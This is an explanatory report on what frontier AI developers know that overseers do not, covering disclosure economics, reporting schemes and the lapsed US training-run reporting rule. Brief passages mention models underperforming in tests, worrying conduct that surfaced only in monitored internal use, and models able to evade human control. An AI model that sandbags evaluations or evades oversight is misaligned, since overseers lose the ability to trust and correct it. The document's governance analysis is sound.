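# What frontier AI developers know and overseers do not, at each stage of development

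## Who knows what and who can act, from planning a model to releasing it

The Collingridge dilemma, set out in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects and hardest to control once they know them. The dilemma takes an unusual form for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because much of the early knowledge already exists. The companies that train the models (the developers) have it, but the regulators, government testers, legislatures, courts and authorised reviewers with a role in checking those companies (the overseers) mostly do not. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things relevant to a decision that another does not.

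### The two halves of the dilemma

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. The first condition fails early on, and the second fails later because by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted from the book by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

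Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later the harms were plain, but change was hard. He called the first situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn". Technologies become harder to change over time partly because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, puts more weight on another cause, which is that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it.

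Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and keeping several technical options open. Croy (1996) argued in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that this approach already requires some ability to predict. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it, so nobody could have known how much to spend on correctability. Croy thought that most technologies allow some prediction, and that the useful work is finding out how far the predictions hold.

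Knowledge of a technology's risks and control over them also vary separately from case to case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of civilian nuclear power. Engineers could not fully calculate the chance of a rare, severe accident, yet control was strong because the danger was concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators and almost everyone agreed on strict safeguards. Frontier AI is also concentrated, since a small number of companies train the models in large data centres, but it lacks that agreement on safeguards. The article places artificial intelligence among the hard cases, describing it as a diffuse set of capabilities whose risks depend heavily on what people do with them.

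### Six stages of development

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes development as a sequence that runs from collecting data to monitoring a model in use. It counts internal and external deployment as one stage, but separating them is useful for questions of oversight because outsiders see far less of internal deployment.

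- Planning covers what a developer decides before training starts: how much computing power to secure, what data to collect and clean, how large a model to aim for.
- Pre-training is the first, large training run on general data, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
- Post-training shapes the model's skills and behaviour through further training, and developers alternate it with tests until the results satisfy them.
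- Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not it ever releases the model.
- Release gives outsiders access, either through the developer's own servers or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- In use after release, people apply the model to tasks of their own while the developer watches for faults and updates it.

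The stages overlap. Staff may work with early versions of a model while post-training continues, and a developer may keep retraining a model that the public already uses.

The table shows what each actor typically knows and can do. A compute threshold (first row) is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Laws set it in FLOP (arithmetic operations), at figures such as 10^25 or 10^26.

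| Stage | Developer | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knows the budget, the data and the intended size; can change or drop the plan | Knows little without a duty to notify; can set rules in advance for runs above a compute threshold | Knows what executives choose to announce; can press legislators |
| Pre-training | Watches the run and early test scores; can pause or stop it | Often does not know that the run is under way; can rarely stop a particular run | Knows almost nothing; has no direct lever |
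| Post-training | Sees skills and failures as they appear; can retrain, add safeguards or run more tests | May test a version if it has early access; can advise, and sometimes press for changes | Depends on leaks and hints; has no direct lever |
| Internal deployment | Has logs of what staff and the model do; can restrict the model or withdraw it | Relies on what the developer reports; can ask questions or investigate where a law allows | Depends on company statements and employees who speak up |
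| Release | Holds the full test results; can delay, limit or cancel the release | Reads the published documents and perhaps its own test results; can warn, and in some places enforce | Reads the published documents and tries the model; can decline to use it |
| Use after release | Sees usage across its own servers; can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but cannot recall downloaded weights | Receives incident reports and complaints; can investigate, fine or restrict | Meets the harms and benefits directly; can complain, sue, publish research and vote |

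Control over a model can fade sooner than control over the car, which faded as millions of people came to drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, which anyone holding them can copy. Once such a model exists, a government can hardly prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore considers both training and releasing a "catastrophically dangerous" model almost impossible to reverse. The argument covers only models that could cause disaster, help build a model that could, or do either after modification. When an ordinary model runs on the developer's servers, much control remains after release, though fixing the model may disrupt the many products that by then depend on it.

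### Why the dilemma differs by actor

In the early stages, only the developer has both the knowledge and the power to act. It can filter the data, stop a training run, retrain a model that behaves badly or decline to release it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but published its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* connects the decision to withhold the model with its skill at cyberattacks.

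A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, as Bengio and colleagues note, while many of the harms fall on people outside the company. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) considers those statements alongside spending on computing power. It cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them with commitments lasting years. Collingridge expected entrenchment to follow wide use, but here some of it comes before the models that the money will pay for have been built.

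Legislatures, by contrast, can ban what a company cannot stop its rivals from doing, but government officials often lack the facts they need to decide when to ban something. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that officials cannot independently establish which systems exist when the models are in internal use. Other dangerous industries give regulators more information. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before they test on anyone.

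Major laws also take years to draft and pass, while the best models improve from month to month. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose strict regulation for now but want governments to start gathering information and hiring experts at once. They argue that recruiting scarce specialists, building secure testing facilities and writing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably act too late.

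A government can find out for itself what a model can do by testing it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. But the government has to rely on the developer to learn how the model was trained or what the developer's staff use it for.

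The public learns about a model mostly at its release, from what the developer chooses or has to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, listed the areas where information was lacking: how developers acquire data, how they handle safety and security, how they test before deployment, and what effects their models have afterwards. Once a model is out, users, independent researchers and journalists add evidence that no company controls. By then, the developer has made its choices about data and training months earlier, so the public can mostly just press for changes to the next model.

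### Knowledge withheld and knowledge nobody has

An overseer may lack facts about a model because the developer has not shared them or because nobody has discovered them. Bengio and colleagues treat these as separate problems. They call the first "information asymmetries", which cover what developers know and others do not, such as the data they trained on, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. The second, "gaps in scientific understanding", covers what developers do not know either. Researchers cannot reliably predict which behaviours will emerge in training, often cannot trace why a model gave a particular output, and cannot count on tests to find every dangerous capability, partly because some models perform worse in tests than elsewhere. Even if researchers solved these scientific problems, developers would still know things about their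 models that overseers do not.

Together the two produce what the same experts call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. This is close to Collingridge's problem, except that some of the evidence the government is waiting for already exists.

Developers can disclose only what they know, and early in training they cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Before training begins, they can forecast its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data, because loss falls in a regular way as they add computing power and data. But some individual skills appear suddenly, so they cannot be extrapolated in this way, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution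 of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also shift a model's performance substantially without any change in pre-training compute. A regulator who learned a run's exact FLOP count on its first day would therefore know how large the run was, but only roughly what kind of model it would produce.

This ignorance has limits, much as Croy expected. Under controlled conditions, accuracy on specific tasks often follows a simple curve as compute grows, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites work that forecasts it reliably. Researchers can also sometimes detect the internal mechanism behind a skill before the skill shows in the model's behaviour. The developer will usually be the first to learn what such advances reveal, because it has the half-trained model to examine. Better science can therefore widen the gap between what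 developers and overseers know, unless reporting keeps up.

Mythos Preview shows how a developer can learn facts about a model that it could not have reported earlier. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for cyberattacks. Digital Watch reports that the ability followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a description of the training plan would not have listed it as a goal. Before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of its behaviour. The most worrying conduct emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Even a fully frank report to a regulator on the day the review ended would have left that conduct out. Once the conduct appeared in the logs, Anthropic knew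 about it and could tell others, and its system card of 7 April (Anthropic, 2026) included a long account of the model's safety tests.

Some facts are missing only because nobody has looked for them. If a developer never tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon, it has no result to disclose, so a duty to disclose results needs to be paired with a duty to run the test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence as well as policies that make it public.

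### Four questions about any disclosure

To assess any attempt to get a developer's knowledge to outsiders, we need to know what the developer disclosed, at which stage, whether the recipient could check it, and whether the recipient could act on it.

A report can contain anything from a notice that a training run exists to the raw results of every test. For models in internal use, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A report may cover one of these fully and omit another. For example, a regulator who learns that a model is powerful still needs to know what staff have connected it to.

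Timing limits what a disclosure can contain. Before pre-training, a developer can disclose its plans, computing power and precautions, but very little about how the model will behave. A disclosure at release can cover months of testing, but by then the overseer can no longer influence how the model was trained. If the weights are downloadable, the overseer can no longer stop them from spreading either.

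Overseers need more than documents to check a developer's work. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, lists seven things that developers and companies deploying AI tend to have and the other side tends to lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs of its use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A company can hand over the first four, but a regulator without the last three may still be unable to repeat any of the company's tests.

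The power to act is separate from knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They observe that, by that standard, independent evaluators today can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

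## Why developers do not disclose everything of their own accord

Under certain conditions, companies will disclose everything they know even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reasoned that if disclosure is free and anyone can check it, people will take silence as a sign of the worst, so almost every company does better by disclosing what it knows. Economists call this "unraveling". Frontier AI meets few of the conditions, and the right remedy depends on which ones it fails to meet.

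### How silence unravels

In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. Buyers infer that a box labelled "at least six apples" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they infer that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. This is true even for a monopolist, because the pressure to disclose comes from buyers' suspicion and not from competitors. Milgrom had regulators in mind as well as shoppers. In his model, the decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism", and the other party responds with full disclosure.

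The same logic applies to the risk of an AI model. Suppose each developer knows its model's risk, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the overseer imposes a penalty, such as a fine or a delay, equal to the risk it expects. A developer that discloses a risk of 30 receives a penalty of 30. If every developer stayed silent, the overseer would expect the average risk, 50, so every developer with a risk below 50 would gain by disclosing it. Those still silent would then have risks between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so those below 75 would gain by disclosing. The average for the rest would then be 87.5, and so on.

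In general, if all developers above some threshold T stay silent, the penalty for silence is (T + 100)/2. That is more than T whenever T is below 100, so a developer just above the threshold would face a smaller penalty by disclosing. Disclosure therefore continues until T reaches 100.

### Adding a cost of disclosure

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost to this picture. It can be the work of proving the information or the damage done when competitors learn it, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains. Call the cost c and measure it in the same units as the penalty. The developer at the threshold must then be indifferent between disclosing (on the left) and staying silent (on the right):

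T + c = (T + 100)/2, which gives T = 100 − 2c.

If c is 20, developers with risks up to 60 disclose. The other 40% stay silent, and the overseer treats them all as having a risk of 80, the average of 60 and 100. A developer with a risk of 95 would lose 115 by disclosing, but loses only 80 by staying silent. A developer with a risk of 65 is treated as riskier than it is, but it also stays silent, because disclosing would bring its total loss to 85. The overseer therefore cannot tell a risk of 65 from a risk of 95, even though differences matter most at this end of the scale. Once c reaches 50, no developer discloses.

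However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive a moderate cost if extreme outcomes are common enough. In the example above, the gap between the threshold and the average of the silent group shrinks as the threshold rises, until it no longer covers the cost. When disasters far worse than an ordinary bad outcome remain fairly likely, the gap need not shrink, so disclosure can still be worth its cost however high the threshold is. Catastrophic AI risk may well be distributed this way. But the argument requires a penalty that keeps growing with the harm, and a company cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets.

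Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts. Managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which would not happen if disclosure had a single fixed cost. The model fit the data better when the cost varied between firms and each firm alone knew its own. If the same is true of AI developers, an overseer cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or protecting an unusually valuable secret.

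### Hiding among the untested

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers withhold even facts whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings, because outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information to withhold.

To see the effect, set the disclosure cost back to zero and suppose that only half of developers have test results. The others have none and cannot prove it. Out of every 200 developers, 100 are untested, with an average risk of 50. Another 100 − T have results above the threshold and keep them quiet, with an average risk of (100 + T)/2. The overseer's estimate for a silent developer is therefore

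[100 × 50 + (100 − T) × (100 + T)/2] / (200 − T).

The developer at the threshold pays T if it discloses, so this estimate must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² − 400T + 20,000 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 100 is T = 200 − 100√2, or about 58.6. Developers with worse results say nothing and pay 58.6. Untested developers also pay 58.6, although their average risk is only 50, because the overseer cannot tell them apart from developers hiding their results.

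This also weakens the incentive to test. A developer that tests faces a penalty equal to its true risk when the result is below 58.6, and a penalty of 58.6 otherwise. Its average penalty is about 41.4, so testing saves it about 17. If the overseer instead assumed that every silent developer had a risk of 100, testing would cut the expected penalty from 100 to 50. A test that cost 30 would then be worth running, but it is not worth running when the penalty for silence is only 58.6.

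### Which conditions frontier AI fails

Voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many ordinary markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, notes that restaurants have usually not shown customers their hygiene reports until regulators required it. The review lists eight assumptions behind unraveling, most of which fit frontier AI poorly.

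*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) names four deterrents to disclosure for developers: losing commercial secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors will not report. Disclosure can also create security risks, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. A result can also expose the company that reports it to regulatory action. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of a finding that a model can infer classified information. These deterrents probably grow stronger as models become more capable, since a company's most dangerous model is often its most valuable secret. If so, they are strongest for the developers whose disclosures matter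 most.

The claims are also hard to check. Grossman distinguished statements such as "ten oranges in this box", which anyone can verify, from a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to test. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Even a precise test score depends on how hard the tester tried. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists ways a company could make a model look less capable than it is, such as putting little effort into the test, giving outside testers a weaker version, or skipping relevant tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that companies might design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, though it also gives benign reasons for them to design their own, such as their knowledge of technical details. If overseers cannot tell a thorough test from a lax one, a developer with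 a safe model gains little by publishing its test results.

Unraveling also assumes a single scale of quality. An AI model has many separate risks, so a developer can report its best results and leave out the rest. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of markets for AI systems, states that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. A reader who does not know which tests a developer ran will not notice the omission.

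Both original models depend on the audience noticing silence. Milgrom's decision-maker can detect any withholding, and Grossman's buyers have the box in front of them. An overseer who does not know that an AI model exists cannot notice that its developer has withheld information about it. Officials can be in that position when a company uses a model only internally, and they can then infer nothing from the absence of a report. In the worked example, a hidden model would draw no penalty, so no developer with any risk to report would gain by coming forward. Unraveling also does not start if the overseer notices the silence but has no power to penalise it.

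Dranove and Jin discuss two further obstacles to disclosure that have parallels in AI. All cigarette makers, even those with less harmful brands, were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the news would reduce demand for every brand. An AI company that reports a dangerous capability may similarly bring stricter rules on itself and the rest of the industry. A firm with good results may also stay quiet because it fears having to publish worse ones later, which is a worry for a developer whose next model will be more capable.

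### When developers honestly expect less harm

In all these examples the developer knows the risk and the overseer does not. Often, though, the developer can only estimate the risk, and it may sincerely expect less harm than a regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, with one developer, N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or try it on a limited group. In the second, it uses anything learned from the trial to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it. The regulator cannot observe how much harm the developer expects.

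The usual economic remedy for harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for that harm. If the regulator collects the tax after the damage, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases systems that society would rather hold back. If the regulator instead charges for expected damage in advance, the correct tax depends on the developer's beliefs, because a more optimistic developer needs a higher tax to correct its judgement. A developer asked about its beliefs would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to lower its bill. A single tax rate for all developers sets the size of the trial correctly only on average.

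Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy that limits the number of users and does not rely on prices.

1. Before any release, the regulator judges how uncertain the harm is. If the uncertainty is low, it permits full release. Otherwise it requires a trial and caps the number of users, with a higher cap when a trial promises more useful information and a lower one when the trial itself could do more damage.
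2. After the trial, the regulator approves wide release if u − h ≥ (N + χ) × H, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the system.

Here u is the system's value to a user, h is the harm the regulator expects it to do to that user, and H is the harm the regulator expects each additional user to cause to every household. The term χ is 1 if the developer suffers from that harm as a household does, and 0 otherwise. The rule does not depend on the developer's beliefs. Because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, each serves as many users as the rule allows, and the outcome is the best one by the regulator's estimates.

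The policy still works when a company can pay only limited damages, whereas charging for harm afterwards does not. If a release cannot be undone, as is nearly the case with downloadable weights, there is no second stage, and the regulator must allow or forbid the release based on what it expects beforehand.

The proof assumes that everyone sees the results of the trial. In practice the developer usually runs the trial and keeps the records, so the regulator would also have to require disclosure, and would again face the problem of results that are hidden or can't be verified. Guerreiro and colleagues say they model honest disagreement, not hidden facts. They conclude that liability for damage works well when developers know far more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example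 of a voluntary trial. Developers in their model also run such trials voluntarily, but on more users than would be best for society.

### A reporting scheme and the failures it addresses

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, designed a reporting scheme around the deterrents they had listed. It divides information into three kinds. The first, on development and deployment, covers expected uses and current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, computing power, data and training methods. Only government bodies receive it. The second, on risks and harms, covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. The third covers mitigations, from technical safeguards to staff screening. Government, other developers and independent experts all receive the second and third kinds, but a developer can see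 other developers' reports only if it contributes its own.

The table matches the scheme's remedies to the failures they address. The first three remedies would work under a voluntary scheme, but the last three need regulation.

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports could reveal trade secrets | Commercially sensitive details go to government only | Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, so they fit both categories |
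| Reports could damage a reputation | Other developers and experts receive reports without the company's name | Readers may recognise a developer from its tests |
| Competitors may not report | Developers commit together and pay a deposit, which they get back in stages for good-faith participation | A company can refuse to join |
| Reports could lead to lawsuits | Safe harbours protect companies from liability that arises from taking part | Protection does not make anyone run a test |
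| Government cannot protect, understand or act on reports | Public money pays for technical staff and secure systems | Expertise takes years to build |
| Reports may be false or incomplete | Legal penalties punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors help to detect it | Auditors need enough access to find the errors |

In the worked example, the remedies for secrecy, reputation and liability all reduce c. Cutting it from 20 to 5 would raise the threshold for disclosure from 60 to 90. Penalties for misreporting restore the assumption that companies cannot lie, and better-resourced officials can help the overseer act on its suspicion. A government would also learn from advance reports on training runs that a model is coming. Under a voluntary scheme, it would learn only about the models of companies that join, so finding out about the others requires a legal duty to notify.

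In their scheme, Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report a set number of days before deployment or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. They also ask developers for the results of safety tests but do not settle which tests to require.

### Objections to compulsion

That last gap matters because forced disclosure can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin trace the argument to Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994), and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings. Kolt and colleagues accept that the same could happen in AI. In the worked example, if the law makes developers disclose any results they have, the overseer knows that a silent developer has not tested and assigns it the average risk of 50. The overseer also assigns developers that test a risk of 50 on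 average. The average reduction in assigned risk that a developer gains by testing therefore falls to zero, from about 17 when developers could hide bad results.

One response is to require the tests themselves. Another is to presume that an untested model is highly dangerous, which in the example brings the saving back up to 50. Developers also have reasons to test that the example leaves out, such as finding faults before customers do. But it is easier to require a test by law than to make a company try hard at it, and companies could still skimp in all the ways listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

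Compelled reports may also leak. Spies and criminals would want a government file on the dangerous capabilities of several companies' models, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could intercept reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. They propose sending sensitive material only to agencies that can protect it, which may not be every agency in the scheme. Having no official channel is also risky. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that the US government had no clear place to receive voluntary reports on AI capabilities, and warned that people who discover a dangerous capability may therefore publish it too early and alert malicious actors.

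Developers may also worry that reports will help rivals catch up. Separating government-only information from shared information addresses much of this worry, since an incident report can describe what went wrong without describing how the developer built the model. It works less well for safety techniques that also improve performance, because a developer could reasonably want to keep those from competitors, while outside experts may need to see them to judge whether a model is safe.

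*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records can protect a company from liability. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not merely by what was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugboats had none. A developer that has documented its precautions can show that it acted reasonably. The paper cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records can reduce exposure to liability. This protection will reassure careful companies more than careless ones, whose records would count against them, so it does not replace a safe harbour or a legal duty.

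Companies may also improve whatever the overseer measures and neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin report that public scores can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly train its model to pass the required tests without making it safer in other ways.

Finally, requiring disclosure may not be worth the cost. Jovanovic showed that when cost is the only reason for silence, a duty to disclose requires more disclosure than is best for society. With c at 20, a duty would force the silent 40% to pay it too, raising the average cost per developer from 12 to 20 while the average penalty stays at 50. The overseer could then tell a model at 65 from one at 95, but that is worth the extra cost only if the overseer would treat the two differently.

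## The United States rule on reporting training runs, 2023 to 2025

For about a year, the largest American developers were legally required to tell the federal government about training runs they had not yet finished. President Biden created this requirement without new legislation, through Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department then ran a mandatory survey and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

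### The order of October 2023

An executive order needs a legal basis to bind private companies, and Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law on national defence. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can meet national defence needs.

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to:

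- models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second.

Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sabotage and intrusion. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they kept the weights secure. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and any steps the developers had taken in response. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require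 developers to run any of these tests.

Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster, even if they trained no models themselves. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers' large training runs. Both measures would have given officials a source of information besides the developer.

### The rule that Commerce proposed

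In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to require regular reports. A company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The proposal raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

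The process had four steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails a notification that includes everything planned for the next six months. A notification on 15 April therefore looks ahead to 15 October.
2. Commerce sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notification or answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it after Commerce points this out.
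4. If Commerce wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.

A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The proposal set no deadline for Commerce to send its questions, which had to cover the topics in the order but could cover others too.

The Defense Production Act forbids publishing the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defence. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little for a company that can afford a run of this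 size.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the proposal that the reports would help ensure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse. Many of the uses listed in the proposal itself were industrial. For example, officials would learn whether to stimulate the development of certain models and which ones were dependable enough for military equipment. The proposal gave Commerce no power to delay or stop a training run. It also didn't set up inspections, although the Act would have permitted them, so officials would mostly have checked answers for gaps and contradictions.

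### What companies reported, and how the duty ended

Commerce sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September it had received initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Some of the developers' knowledge therefore reached the government, but the responses are confidential, and the public does not know which runs or test results they described. Commerce wrote in September 2024 that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the 10^26 threshold, so the responses about models above it probably described plans more than finished systems.

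Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that until shortly before then, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's own blog post, so even a bare list of plans was new.

The quarterly reports seem never to have begun. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still described the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and no final version appears to have followed before Executive Order 14110 was revoked two months later. A note to the United States Code, reproduced by CounselStack, records that Executive Order 14148 revoked the whole order. This removed the instruction to Commerce but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the Act again while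 it remains in force.

No federal duty has replaced it. An executive order of June 2026 expanded voluntary oversight of advanced models but did not introduce licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accord AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary.

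### A planned run under the proposed rule

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and that on 20 March a company approved a run on 50,000 chips, to start on 1 July and last 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at most. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

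50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

The run is above the threshold, so the company must report it. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and under the proposal each such step counted as two operations. If the company counted each step as one operation, it would get 0.8 × 10^26 and conclude that it had nothing to report.

The owner would not have to report the cluster itself, because its theoretical maximum of 5 × 10^19 operations per second is half the reporting threshold. A cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in 29 days at 40% of full speed.

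The table follows the run through the quarterly timetable, assuming that Commerce takes ten days to send its questions each time.

| Date in 2025 | Event | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The company approves the run | Nothing |
| 15 April | First notification is due | The company plans a run above 10^26 operations before 15 October |
| 25 May | Answers to the first questions are due | Details of the plan, security measures, ownership of the weights |
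| 1 July | Training starts | Nothing new |
| 15 July | Second notification is due | Any change to the plan |
| 27 August | The run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing new |
| 28 September | Training ends | Nothing new |
| 15 October | Third notification is due | The run has taken place |
| 24 November | Answers to the new questions are due | Results of any red-team tests |

Commerce would have had 77 days' warning before training started, enough time for government testers to plan their work or for security agencies to offer help. Nobody would have known at that point what the model could do. Test results would have come eight weeks after the end of training. If the company had released the model on 1 November, the public could have been using it for three weeks before the results were due.

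How much warning Commerce gets also depends on when the company approves the run. If it had done so on 20 April, just after a reporting date, its first notification would have been due on 15 July, two weeks into training. A company that approved and started a 90-day run on 16 April could have finished it before having to report anything. This would be rare, because companies prepare for runs of this size long in advance, but they could disagree with Commerce about when preparation becomes a plan. Requiring companies to notify Commerce a fixed number of days before training would have closed this gap.

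### Why compute is a good alarm and a poor measure of danger

The order defined dual-use models partly by what they can do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Nobody can apply that definition with confidence to a model that does not exist yet. But a company can estimate how much compute a training run will use, because it has to reserve the chips and budget for the electricity before it starts. A compute threshold is also easy to write into law, and it exempts the many companies that could never afford such a run.

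But compute gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do, partly because what a model learns also depends on its training data. The order allowed for this by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower. A developer had to report a biological model trained with 10^24 operations, but not a general model trained with 90 times as many.

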